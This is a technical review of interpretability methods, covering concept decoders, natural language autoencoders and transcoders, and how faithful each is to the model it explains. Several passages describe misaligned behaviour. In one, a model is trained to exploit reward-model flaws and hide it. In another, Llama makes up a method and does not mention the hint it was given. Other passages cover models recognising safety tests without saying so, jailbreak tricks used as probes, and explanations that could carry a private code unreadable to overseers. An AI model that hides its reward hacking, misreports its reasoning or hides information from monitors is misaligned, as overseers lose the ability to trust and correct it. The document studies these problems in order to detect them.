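Because the encoder never receives the question, its concepts have to serve many possible questions. A person can check which concepts were active when the decoder produced an answer, since the decoder never receives the original activations. Most concept bottleneck models use concepts named in advance, but here an automated pipeline describes them after training.

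The first training stage uses passages of web text, each cut into three stretches of 16 tokens. The subject model processes the first two stretches, the encoder takes the activations from the second, and the decoder predicts the third:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{16} \ln p_D\big(s_t \mid s_1, \dots, s_{t-1},\ a'_1, \dots, a'_{16}\big)$$

Here $s_t$ is the actual next token in the passage, so the target at this stage is a true label rather than the subject model's behaviour. Huang and colleagues expected better results from matching the subject model's probabilities with a KL loss, but that loss made the concepts' interpretability level off earlier.

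In the second stage, they froze the encoder and finetuned the decoder on questions about what the subject model assumes about a user, such as the user's marital status. The data set keeps only dialogues in which the subject model's answers to several questions fit the assumption, so these labels do depend on its behaviour. They trained on 78 kinds of assumption and held out gender and age for testing. On gender and age, the PCD matched a decoder with no bottleneck when the first stage used at least 36 million tokens. A PCD with an encoder from an ordinary SAE did poorly, which suggests that the encoder and decoder need to be trained together.

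### Concepts that stop being active

In a run of 72 million tokens, nearly a third of the concepts became inactive. Huang and colleagues added a loss that finds the set $I$ of 500 inactive concepts whose input patterns $w_i$ best match the current activation, and moves them slightly towards it:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{aux}} = -\frac{\epsilon}{500} \sum_{i \in I} w_i \cdot a, \qquad \epsilon = 10^{-4}$$

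A concept counts as inactive if it has not been among the top 16 for a million tokens. An added loss term rewards an inactive concept for being close to active, whether or not it helps with prediction. Once the concept is active again, the main loss can shape it. With this term, over 90% of concepts stayed in use. Interpretability scores also kept rising between 36 and 72 million tokens, whereas they stalled without it.

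With fewer than 36 million tokens of training, PCD concepts were easier to describe than SAE features, including those from SAEs with 50 active features per token. With more training, the SAEs with 50 active features overtook the PCD, whose scores levelled off at around 100 million tokens. To find the cause, the researchers trained SAEs on KL divergence in the model's outputs, as Braun and colleagues had done, and the scores of these SAEs levelled off in the same way. The researchers suggest that prediction-based targets may be too easy to satisfy and so provide a weaker training signal than reconstruction.

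### What the decoder reported

One experiment used jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving harmful instructions. Huang and colleagues combined 50 harmful requests with three known tricks and asked the decoder what the assistant was thinking about. When the prompt hid the request in a story about a dream, the PCD named the harmful act 50% of the time, compared with less than 30% for every other method. With another trick, removing the bottleneck at test time more than tripled the PCD's success rate, so the list of 16 concepts must have left out relevant information.

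In another experiment, the user asked for a high-numbered prime, such as the 9,973rd, and supplied the answer as a "top-secret shortcut". When asked afterwards how it found the answer, Llama tended to make up a clever method. The PCD and the decoder without a bottleneck tended to mention the shortcut.

In both results, the decoder could have answered correctly just by recovering the prompt's words from the activations, because the harmful request and the hint are both in the prompt. The results therefore don't show that the decoder detected what the subject model was doing. The researchers checked that Llama could not answer without the hint, so the hint was useful in every prompt that contained it. Tests on prompts where the model ignored the hint would show whether the decoder detects the model's use of the hint or only its presence in the prompt.

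Two other experiments are harder to explain this way. In one, the researchers added a vector for a concept, such as oceans, to the activations for the message "Hi." The PCD named a directly relevant concept much more often than either the subject model or the decoder without a bottleneck, although the text contained no clue. An SAE's features included more directly relevant concepts than the PCD's list did, so the PCD's advantage here came from its decoder. In the other experiment, Llama was asked to compare decimals and often got them wrong, for example answering that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and concepts related to dates were among the most active in over 90% of cases. Earlier work had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects this mistake, which is independent evidence that date concepts contribute to it.

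The evidence on refusals is weaker. When Llama refuses a harmful request, it usually cites the user's safety, but the decoder cited legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentions legal contexts. That description also mentions full stops and references to future events, so the concept may be active on much other text. Some agreement between the decoder's answer and the active concepts is also unsurprising, because the answer depends on those concepts.

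### Answers from the decoder's own knowledge

A decoder that recognises "France" in an activation can answer "the euro" from its own knowledge, even if the subject model doesn't know France's currency. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo et al., 2025) tested two older methods for this problem. One is LatentQA's finetuning method, on which the PCD's decoder is based. The other is Patchscopes, which inserts an activation into a model's prompt without further training.

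Each task required a fact, such as a country's currency or an athlete's sport. As a baseline, the same language model answered from the original text, without access to activations.

| Model | Finetuned decoder | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Li and colleagues then trained another model to recover the input text from Llama's activations, and had an ordinary Llama answer from the recovered text. This two-step method also had an average accuracy of 0.64, so the finetuned decoder could have got its results the same way, by recovering the input and answering from its own knowledge. In another test, the decoder contained facts that the target model lacked, and it often gave answers from its own knowledge as if they came from the activations.

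Li and colleagues did not test PCDs. A PCD's decoder starts as a copy of the subject model, so both store roughly the same facts. This overlap makes wrong answers of this kind less likely, but also makes it harder to tell which model the information in an answer comes from.

### Rebuilding an activation from text

NLAs use a target that depends on the activation itself. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained them on several of Anthropic's Claude models. The first half, the verbalizer, is a copy of the target model that receives an activation $h$ in place of one token in its prompt and writes an explanation $z$. The second half, the reconstructor, is a copy of the target model's layers up to the one that $h$ came from. It processes the explanation and outputs an estimate of $h$. The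 loss is the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z \sim AV(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\|h - AR(z)\|^2\big]$$

where $AV$ is the verbalizer and $AR$ the reconstructor. Both vectors have length 1, so the error equals 2 minus twice their cosine similarity, and only direction counts.

A language model has never been given one of its own middle-layer activations in place of a word, so an untrained verbalizer writes nonsense. The researchers therefore used a warm start. They cut off passages at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to guess the four or five features that a model would rely on most to predict what comes next. They finetuned the verbalizer to produce these guesses from the activation at the end of the truncated passage, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the guesses. At this stage, an NLA typically explains 30–40% of the variance in the activations.

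The next stage uses reinforcement learning, because an explanation is a series of separate word choices and no gradient can pass back through it. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several explanations of the same activation. Each one earns a reward based on how well the reconstructor does with it:

$$r(h, z) = -\|h - AR(z)\|^2$$

Training makes explanations with above-average rewards more likely. A penalty keeps the verbalizer's wording close to that of the warm start. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same explanations by ordinary regression. Explained variance rose to 60–80% in the finished NLAs. For Gemma 3 27B, this stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end graphics processors and raised explained variance from 38% to 71%.

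The reward does not measure whether the text is true or readable. In early runs without the warm start, the text sometimes turned into gibberish while the reconstruction improved.

### Do the explanations become more informative?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested this in five settings where they knew some of what an activation should contain. Results improved during training for all three Claude models, though sometimes only slightly. The NLA for Claude Opus 4.6, for example, went from 83% to 86% on a set of classification questions. A language model with access to the original text would do well on all five tests, so the tests are mainly useful for comparing stages of training.

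Edits to an explanation give more direct evidence that it describes something the model uses. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended with "grab it", and the explanation at the end of that line mentioned a rabbit. The researchers changed the words about rabbits to words about mice, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference $\Delta$ to the original activation:

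$$h \;\rightarrow\; h + \alpha\,\|h\|\,\frac{\Delta}{\|\Delta\|}$$

At a high enough strength $\alpha$, the model stopped ending the poem with "rabbit" and most often used "mouse" or "house" instead. This worked only about half the time, and some of the endings were odd. Completely replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on Opus 4.6, but it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 at a layer already known to be involved in planning rhymes.

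A second edit did not name the desired output. Opus 4.6 was told in its instructions that even numbers would earn a reward, and it almost always gave an even number although the user asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation and adding the resulting vector made odd answers more common, and worked better than adding a random vector.

### Use in audits

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to investigate Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned the language long before the model wrote in it, and sometimes before anything in the prompt suggested it. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. The explanations were useful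 even if some details were wrong, because they led to a guess that people could check.

They also used NLAs to look for signs that the model recognised a safety test without mentioning it. For each transcript, they generated explanations at 50 random tokens and flagged the transcript if any explanation referred to a test. They flagged 4% of ordinary coding sessions, and more than 5% of transcripts in 10 of 16 evaluations. In seven of these ten, the model's output never mentioned that it might be in a test. More realistic prompts tended to lower the rate of flagged transcripts, and steering the model's activations towards or away from awareness of being tested changed the rate as expected.

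The rates are hard to interpret as measurements of what the model believed. The verbalizer is a copy of Opus 4.6, so it could infer from an activation about an implausible blackmail plot that the scene is a test, even if the original model had not. The steering results show that explanations respond to a signal about testing when one is present, but they do not show that every mention of testing comes from such a signal. On the blackmail evaluation, the model also openly mentioned a test in more transcripts than the NLA flagged.

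In another experiment, an AI agent had to find the cause of strange behaviour in a version of Haiku 3.5. Researchers had trained this version on documents about a fictional study of flaws in reward models, which score a model's answers during training. They then taught it to exploit the flaws, for example by adding chocolate to recipes, and to hide this. Agents with an NLA could identify the cause without access to the training data. SAEs did not reliably help.

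Neither the NLA nor the SAE saw the fictional documents during its own training, but the NLA started as a copy of the altered model, which had already learned them. Its explanations could therefore mention the fictional study because the verbalizer had learned about it rather than because the activation contained it. This would be an example of the problem Li and colleagues describe, though the information is useful to an auditor either way. There is some evidence that the activation does matter, since explanations from NLAs trained at a later layer of the same model did not mention reward models, although they often mentioned the specific quirks.

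### False details that help reconstruction

Many statements in NLA explanations are false. For Opus 4.6, a language model judged 64% of statements about a text's theme to be accurate, compared with 28% of those about named people or things and 24% of those about finer details. Statements that recurred at several nearby tokens were more reliable. The rate of false statements stayed roughly flat during training, even though removing true statements hurt reconstruction more than removing false ones.

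In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that the problem got worse as reconstruction improved. In one of their examples, the text gives a singer's stage name and then his real name, Di'Jonn Grizzell. The explanation correctly conveys that the text is about someone's real name, but gives "Kristopher Ellis" and two other invented names.

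The reward can favour text with invented details. Suppose the words "a stage name" let the reconstructor reach a cosine similarity of 0.70 with the true activation, for an error of 0.60. Adding an invented real name might raise the similarity to 0.75, perhaps because it makes the reconstruction more like those of other texts about names. The error would then fall to 0.50, and training would make the false version more likely.

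Explanations became more useful at the same time. Another language model answered a question using either the explanation of the relevant text or that of a closely related text with a different answer, a comparison meant to rule out general clues such as the topic. The advantage of the matching explanation roughly doubled during training. Explanations can thus contain more information even as a larger share of their statements is false.

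Lek and colleagues also point out a limit of the reconstruction target. Given an explanation $z$, the best possible reconstructor returns the average direction of all the activations that could have led to it, and its expected error is

$$2 - 2\,\|\mu(z)\|, \qquad \mu(z) = \mathbb{E}[h \mid z]$$

Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right. An explanation that rules out up and down halves the possibilities, but left and right still average to zero. The error therefore remains 2, and the verbalizer gets no extra reward for the information.

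Flow-NLA instead gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the explanation, and rewards the verbalizer for helping to remove the noise. In the same example, a noisy copy might lie between up and right, and an explanation that rules out up would be enough to identify the original as right. The table shows the percentage of statements that the source text contradicts or doesn't support.

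| Target model | Anthropic's released NLA | Retrained NLA | Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.6 | 83.7 | 71.9 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 83.1 | 77.8 | 60.8 |
| Apertus v1.5 8B | none | 81.3 | 72.8 |

Flow-NLA kept most of the gain in usefulness, but most of its statements still failed the test. These percentages probably overstate how many statements are false, because a reasonable guess about what comes next can count as unsupported. They also measure only agreement with the text, and an explanation could describe the text perfectly without describing what the model does with it.

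### Changing the initial guesses

Lek and colleagues cite an experiment from the summer of 2026 that tested how much NLAs depend on Claude's initial guesses. The experimenters used Anthropic's code to train NLAs on Qwen2.5-7B and changed only the guesses.

In the first version of the test, every initial guess included the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed." Reinforcement learning removed it completely within 100 steps, about an eighth of the run. Explanations have a length limit, and a sentence that never changes takes up space without helping to tell activations apart. In a second version, Claude worked a love of Carthage into its descriptions, which is harder to remove. After 100 steps, 9% of explanations mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did. NLAs thus seem fairly robust to opinions in the initial guesses that are unrelated to the activation.

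In the third version, the experimenters asked Claude for guesses that were related to the text but false. Given an advertisement for a Latin American textile workshop, for example, Claude guessed that the craft came from Portuguese fishing villages. Another Claude model then judged the statements in the trained NLA's explanations of 1,000 new texts.

| Initial guesses | Explained variance after training | True statements, before reinforcement learning | True statements, after |
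|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The two NLAs reconstructed activations about equally well, although one made true statements roughly ten times as often as the other. A user relying on explained variance would have had almost no warning of this difference. Reinforcement learning also made the ordinary NLA less truthful, as it did in the reruns by Lek and colleagues.

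The false guesses still contained information about the text, which helps explain the result. Claude almost always quoted the last words of the text correctly. The last paragraph of an explanation, which covers the final token, accounts for most of the reconstruction, and an NLA trained only on that paragraph reached an explained variance of 0.67. The false details may also vary with the text in ways the reconstructor can learn.

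In response to a reader's question, one of the experimenters trained another NLA that began by trying to quote the last 64 tokens. After the warm start, its explained variance was 0.19, compared with 0.35 for an ordinary NLA, but reinforcement learning brought it to 0.67 as well. Its explanations looked like imitations of the original text, with roughly the right tone or topic but mostly wrong details. So very different kinds of text can satisfy the target almost equally well.

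The experiment used one small model and a fifth of the usual number of documents. Its best NLA was also much less truthful than Anthropic's NLA for Opus 4.6, even though Anthropic's had a lower explained variance (0.61). Larger models may write more accurate explanations, but if so, the improvement doesn't show up in the reconstruction score.

### Private codes

A separate worry is that the verbalizer and reconstructor could develop a code of their own. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that no reconstruction score can rule this out. Let $\pi$ be any consistent relabelling of texts, such as one that swaps "dog" and "cat". If the verbalizer applies $\pi$ to every explanation and the reconstructor first reverses it, then

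$$AR\big(\pi^{-1}(\pi(z))\big) = AR(z)$$

Every reconstruction is unchanged, but a person who reads the words literally will be wrong about every dog and cat.

The warm start and the penalty for straying from it favour ordinary English, so experiments are needed to show whether such codes arise. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, reordered their paragraphs and translated them into French, and explained variance fell only slightly. A code based on particular words or their order should not survive these changes, so most of the useful information seems to be in the ordinary meaning. But these tests do not detect false statements, because the changes leave false details, such as invented names, in place.

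Denamganaï swapped in a reconstructor that had never trained with the verbalizer. For the Qwen2.5-7B NLA, the new reconstructor recognised true descriptions at least as well as the original. For Gemma 3 12B, the original had an advantage in some tests, which suggests that it and the verbalizer partly shared a private code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) also distinguishes a co-trained reconstructor's scores from an independent one's, and judges each statement in an explanation separately.

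### Identifying a text and describing it

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that reconstruction tests whether an explanation contains enough information to pick out an activation. A wrong description can do that, just as "the man with the umbrella" can pick out the right person in a crowd even if he is actually carrying a walking stick.

Denamganaï measured the difference using about 95 real conversations for each of two models. For each conversation, a language model wrote a short true account and then several false versions that changed one or two details. A second language model, or the NLA's own reconstructor, tried to pick out the true account from the NLA's explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement over a baseline with shuffled explanations:

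$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{shuffled score}}{\text{perfect score} - \text{shuffled score}}$$

When the alternatives described other conversations, the gains for Qwen were 58–74%. When they were false versions of the same conversation, a language model that read the explanation gained only 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma. Given the full transcript, the same model gained 92–100%. Two other methods of turning activations into text did not close this gap either.

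Anyone with the transcript can already check these facts, so the more important test is whether explanations add information the transcript lacks. Denamganaï gave the models multiple-choice questions with a hint in the prompt, then ran them again without the hint to see whether it had changed the answer. A linear probe could detect the hint's influence in the activation, but the NLA explanations never mentioned the hint, and readers could recover little about its influence from them.

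### Predicting what would change an answer

PCDs and NLAs should both help people predict what a model will do. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tests this with unusual behaviour found in real conversations. Several of the NLA's developers co-wrote the paper. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was wrong about the range of a programming function called randomNum in 26 of 30 responses. When the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in one of 30.

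An AI agent had to predict whether such an edit would change the behaviour. It always had the transcript, and in some runs it could also consult an NLA, an SAE or an activation oracle, which is a model trained to answer questions about activations. None of the three improved its predictions for either of the two models in the main tests. The researchers got the same result with different agents, prompts and settings. The tools did not include PCDs.

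The tools' outputs usually mentioned both the feature that the edit changed and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected them. When an edit changed the behaviour, the NLA's text stated the causal link in only 0.6% of cases. The reconstruction target does little to encourage such statements, since a list of what is present in an activation can be enough to rebuild it.

Karvonen and colleagues then used the outcomes of these edits as a training target, finetuning models to predict, with a yes or no, whether a given edit would change their own behaviour. The improvement carried over to new conversations and to a separate test with planted hints. These yes-or-no answers don't explain the behaviour, though, and training the same models to write out its causes gave mixed results.

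## Matching outputs by a different mechanism

Transcoders and similar components can match their target output on every training input and still compute it differently from the original model, which would make them mechanistically unfaithful.

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, links this concern to the move from SAEs to transcoders. An SAE only describes what an activation contains, but a transcoder replaces a computation. A transcoder can therefore have readable features and a low error while computing the output differently from the original model. The two computations may then give different results on unfamiliar inputs, where a trustworthy explanation would be most useful.

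An ordinary transcoder can't diverge very far from the model's mechanism, because it has to predict each layer's true output after a single nonlinear step. Olah compares this to two sorting algorithms that must have the same memory contents after every step, and so are probably the same algorithm. The constraint is weaker for cross-layer transcoders, whose features can write several layers ahead, and absent for circuits that only have to produce the right final answer.

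### A feature for one data point

Olah's example is a layer that computes the absolute value of each input coordinate with two ReLU neurons:

$$|x_i| = \text{ReLU}(x_i) + \text{ReLU}(-x_i)$$

For $x_i = -0.7$, the first neuron gives 0 and the second gives 0.7. Transcoders trained on this layer learned almost exactly these two features for each coordinate when every coordinate was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1.

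Olah then made 5% of the training inputs identical, using the point $p = (1, 1, 1, 0, 0, \dots)$. The transcoder learned an additional "datapoint feature" that detects $p$ and writes the whole output at once. A simple version adds

$$p \cdot \text{ReLU}(p^{\top} x - 2)$$

to the output. At $x = p$, the dot product is 3, so the feature has an activity of 1 and writes (1, 1, 1, 0, …), which is correct. An input with only one nonzero coordinate can't bring the dot product above 1, so the feature stays off. The ordinary features for the first three coordinates rotate slightly so that they are inactive at $p$ and don't write the same output a second time.

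The original layer processes $p$ like any other input, so only the transcoder has memorised it. A datapoint feature would be accurate if the original layer had also memorised $p$, as language models probably do with some text.

The sparsity penalty makes this worthwhile. The faithful solution needs three active features at $p$, and the datapoint feature replaces them with one. If each active feature adds $\mu$ to the loss and $p$ makes up a fraction $r$ of the data, the change lowers the average penalty by $2\mu r$ but adds some error elsewhere. The reduction is zero if there is no repetition or no penalty. This agrees with Olah, who varied both and found that their product determined whether datapoint features formed.

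### Matching slopes as well as outputs

Both solutions give (1, 1, 1) on the first three coordinates at $p$. If the first coordinate rises to 1.1, the original layer gives (1.1, 1, 1), but the datapoint feature gives (1.1, 1.1, 1.1). Their Jacobians at $p$ show the difference:

$$J_{\text{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\text{TC}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

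The squared difference between the tables is 6, although the output error is zero. Rescaling the feature can't fix this, because a single feature always changes its outputs in fixed proportions, whereas the original layer can change each one separately.

Jacobian matching adds this squared difference to the training loss. Computing the full tables for a real layer would take far too much compute, so Olah compares the effects of small changes in random directions $v$:

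$$\mathbb{E}_v\, \big\| J_{\text{MLP}}\, v - J_{\text{TC}}\, v \big\|^2$$

On average, this equals the full difference up to a constant, and it takes little compute. For $v = (1, 0, 0)$, the original layer's output changes by (1, 0, 0) and the datapoint feature's output changes by (1, 1, 1), so the squared difference is 2.

In the toy problem, the added term removed the datapoint feature. The ordinary features for the first three coordinates remained slightly rotated.

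A transcoder can also partly satisfy this term without becoming more faithful. For example, the feature $\text{ReLU}(10x - 9.9)$ has a slope of 10 at $x = 1$ but an activation of only 0.1, so it can correct the slopes while adding little to an L1 penalty. Olah found that this was less of a problem with a tanh penalty, which is closer to a fixed penalty for each active feature.

A perfect match may not be desirable if the original model uses superposition. Suppose it spreads one feature over ten neurons that also help to represent other things. When that feature is active, Olah expects the layer's slopes to have one strong component for the feature and nine weak ones from the neurons' other roles. A transcoder would do better to ignore the weak ones. Existing transcoders could improve a lot before this matters, given that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured a cosine similarity of about 0.3 between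 a transcoder's slopes and those of a Gemma layer. Olah calls the results very preliminary and reports no test of Jacobian matching on a language model.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Each feature of a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) reads the residual stream at one layer and has a separate output direction for that layer's MLP and every later one. In the version that Ameisen and colleagues trained, the features at layer $\ell$ and the reconstruction of that layer's MLP output are

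$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

and the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{\ell} \|\hat y^{\ell} - y^{\ell}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\|w_i^{\ell}\|\, a_i^{\ell}\big)$$

Here $w_i^{\ell}$ is all of a feature's output directions joined into one vector, and $\lambda$ and $c$ are constants. The target is still local, since each reconstruction has to match the true output of one MLP, but features from any earlier layer can contribute to that reconstruction.

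A cross-layer transcoder (CLT) merges features that a model repeats across layers. In many models the residual stream grows from layer to layer, so the model has to keep rewriting old information so that newer information doesn't drown it out. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders produce a path of seven features that all represent Copenhagen. The CLT replaces these seven with features in layer 1.

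To build a replacement model, Ameisen and colleagues replace every MLP's output with the CLT's reconstruction and let the attention layers run as usual. Their largest CLT for the 18-layer model has 10 million features and a normalised error of about 11.5%, but the resulting replacement model reached only 50% top-1 agreement with the original.

The local version for a single prompt is exact because it adds the missing part of each MLP output, $\epsilon^{\ell} = y^{\ell} - \hat y^{\ell}$, as a constant. This would work for any CLT, even one whose features were all inactive. In that case, $\hat y^{\ell}$ would be zero and the constants would supply every MLP output.

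The Copenhagen prompt gives a reason to doubt that the CLT works the same way as the original model. In the per-layer graph, Copenhagen features activate a Denmark feature, and Copenhagen and Denmark features then reinforce each other through later layers. The CLT's graph shows none of this. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the original model works this way, the CLT is unfaithful here.

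### How two steps become one

Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits*, tested this on a network whose mechanism they knew because they had set its weights by hand. It takes four inputs, each +1 or −1, and checks whether $a$ differs from $b$ and $c$ differs from $d$. The first layer has four neurons, and the second has one:

$$e = \text{ReLU}(a - b - 1), \quad f = \text{ReLU}(b - a - 1), \quad g = \text{ReLU}(c - d - 1), \quad h = \text{ReLU}(d - c - 1)$$

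$$i = \text{ReLU}(e + f + g + h - 1)$$

If $a = 1$ and $b = -1$, then $e = 1$ and $f = 0$. Each pair that differs contributes 1, so the second layer outputs 1 only if both pairs differ.

The researchers trained a CLT with 32 features per layer on all 16 possible inputs. It reconstructed both layers perfectly, but no second-layer feature was ever active. Four first-layer features each detected one of the four inputs whose answer is yes, and wrote the second layer's output directly. Four others each detected a pair with equal values. Per-layer transcoders also reconstructed both layers perfectly, but their second-layer features read only $e$, $f$, $g$ and $h$, as the original neuron does.

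It is easy to write a one-step formula of this kind for the final output:

$$\begin{aligned} i' = {} & \text{ReLU}(a - b + c - d - 3) + \text{ReLU}(a - b - c + d - 3) \\ & + \text{ReLU}(-a + b + c - d - 3) + \text{ReLU}(-a + b - c + d - 3) \end{aligned}$$

It agrees with the original on all 16 inputs, but not when someone changes an internal value.

| Situation | $e + f + g + h$ | Original output | One-step output |
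|---|---|---|---|
| Both pairs differ | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| One pair differs | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither pair differs | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Both pairs differ, but $e$ is forced from 1 to 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The sparsity penalty favours the one-step solution because it rises only a little when an active feature writes to another layer. Suppose $c$ is 1 and a feature with an activity of 1 writes a vector of length 1 to a single layer. Its penalty is $\tanh(1) \approx 0.76$. If it also writes a vector of length 1 to a later layer, the joined vector has length $\sqrt{2}$ and the penalty rises only to 0.89. Using a second feature for the later layer would bring the total to 1.52. A TopK rule limits only the number of active features, so it does not penalise writing to additional layers.

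A shallow imitation of a deep computation usually needs many more features in total. The penalty depends on how many features are active at once, not on this total, so a large dictionary can still hold many rarely active shortcuts. Lange and colleagues acknowledge that having only 16 inputs makes a lookup table unusually easy. Such shortcuts may often be impractical for language models, which receive an enormous range of inputs.

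### Evidence from language models

If CLTs take shortcuts, their early layers should have more active features than their later ones. Lange and colleagues found this in GPT-2 small, where the first layer often had more than three times as many active features as later layers. Per-layer transcoders trained the same way had similar numbers at every layer. On Gemma 2 2B, features in the first two layers supplied nearly all of the CLT's contributions to the top prediction, while the per-layer transcoders' contributions were spread evenly across layers.

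However, a CLT that works as intended would also shift activity towards early layers. When it merges seven Copenhagen features into one, the merged feature counts only at the layer it reads from. The researchers concede that a feature that really persists across layers can look the same as a shortcut past them.

Newer data on Qwen3-8B shows a milder shift. In *Cross-Layer TopK*, Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a CLT with 360 total active features per token and learned how to divide them among 36 layers during training. The middle layers, which are the hardest to reconstruct, received the most, peaking at 14.4 in layer 16. But layer 3 received 13.8 despite its low error, and the last layer received only 0.9. Like Lange and colleagues, Zhuo and colleagues attribute the early layers' allocation to the ability of early features to write to all later layers with little extra overhead.

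Letting training divide the active features among layers raised the average replacement score to 0.617, from 0.577 for a CLT with ten active features at every layer. The higher score doesn't show that the graphs became more faithful. A shortcut that reconstructs the later layer perfectly leaves no error there, so the score counts the skipped step as explained.

The most detailed example from Lange and colleagues uses the MIT licence, a short legal text included with a lot of software. After "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or", Gemma 2 2B predicts "sell". Using per-layer transcoders, they traced this prediction to two groups of late features, one promoting forms of "sell" and the other promoting present-tense verbs after a list of such verbs. Weakening the second group changed the prediction to "selling".

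The verb features also respond to text other than the licence. They were active in 11 of 20 new prompts with lists of present-tense verbs and in none of 20 control prompts, and suppressing them had a similar effect on an invented licence. The researchers found no counterpart to these features in the CLT. Its graph connects the prediction mostly to features in the first two layers that detect individual tokens or are active almost everywhere. A reader of that graph would conclude that the model had simply memorised the licence, whereas the per-layer graph suggests that the model used general grammar with a small memorised correction.

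The steering experiments support the per-layer account because they show that the verb direction affects the original model's predictions. But they don't show that the model uses this direction as an intermediate step in exactly the way the graph suggests. Lange and colleagues accept that the CLT, rather than the per-layer transcoders, could be right in this case.

Broader tests don't clearly favour either design. When Ameisen and colleagues perturbed replacement models built from each, the resulting changes were about equally accurate in direction. Per-layer transcoders had a lower error one layer after the perturbation, but in the largest versions their errors then grew slightly faster.

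### Objections and possible fixes

In an online discussion of the CLT work, one reader asked the researchers to try inputs other than +1 and −1. The reader thought unfaithfulness matters only if it leads to wrong predictions about behaviour on new inputs. One of the researchers replied that correct predictions are not enough for faithfulness, since two different methods of multiplication can give the same answer for every pair of numbers.

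The one-step formula above shows that testing on new inputs can miss the problem. The formula agrees with the original network for all values between −1 and 1, including fractions, but can differ outside that range. With $a = b = 0$, $c = 1.5$ and $d = -1.5$, the original gives 1 and the formula gives 0. The trained CLT may fail sooner, but the example shows that even a wide range of test inputs would not be enough. The reader's standard is reasonable for someone who only wants to predict outputs. But people also use these graphs to decide which internal features to suppress, and for that purpose the last row of the table is a wrong prediction too.

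Another reader suggested that the CLT might just have missed one feature in the licence example. The researchers answered that their point was the incentive to miss such features, and that they were working on more examples. Until those exist, the evidence that the shortcut is possible (the toy network) is much stronger than the evidence that it is common (the licence example).

Lange and colleagues considered the most promising fix to be summing the lengths of a feature's output vectors instead of taking the length of the joined vector. A reader who tried this on CLTs for Qwen 3 saw little change in how the active features were spread across layers. The tanh may explain why, since in the earlier example the penalty for writing to two layers would rise only from 0.89 to $\tanh(2) \approx 0.96$, still far below the 1.52 for two features.

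Another option is to let each feature write only to the next few layers. In an 80-layer model, a limit of five layers would reduce the decoder matrices from 3,240 to about 400, which would also save compute. Shortcuts within the five layers would remain possible.

### Circuits pruned to solve a task

Gao and colleagues find the circuit for a task in a weight-sparse Transformer by looking for the smallest set of nodes, such as neurons and residual-stream channels, that still solves the task when all other nodes are held at constant values. The target is the correct next token, so the circuit doesn't have to solve the task in the same way as the full model.

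The post *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reports a replication on two-layer models trained on short stories. It largely confirms that sparse models have smaller circuits than dense ones and that these circuits look readable, but it also gives four kinds of evidence that the circuits misdescribe the model.

One test used a nonsense task in which the circuit had to predict "is" after "when leo went to the woods," and "when" if the name was female. A circuit of about 30 nodes did this with more than 95% accuracy. The real task, predicting "he" or "she", needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss. The difference is somewhat reassuring, but the search could evidently assemble a behaviour that training was unlikely to have taught the model. Choosing which nodes to remove is a kind of training, and earlier work found that it can produce good results on image tasks even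 in networks with random weights.

A second problem appeared in a circuit for the real pronoun task. In the full model, one attention head attends strongly from the last word to the name. The circuit includes none of the nodes that compute this pattern, so its version of the head attends equally to every token. The circuit still works because the remaining nodes the head reads from are active almost only on names, so the head can pass on little else. An explanation based on this circuit would leave out how the full model finds the name.

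Nodes can also behave differently after pruning. One node in a circuit for recognising questions separates questions from statements, but in the full model its activity at the end of a sentence doesn't predict which kind of sentence it was. Another node tracks the gender of the first name only after pruning. A third node is weaker evidence of a change. It is negative for female names in the circuit and positive for male names in the full model, but since it is higher for male names in both, it might carry the same information with a different baseline.

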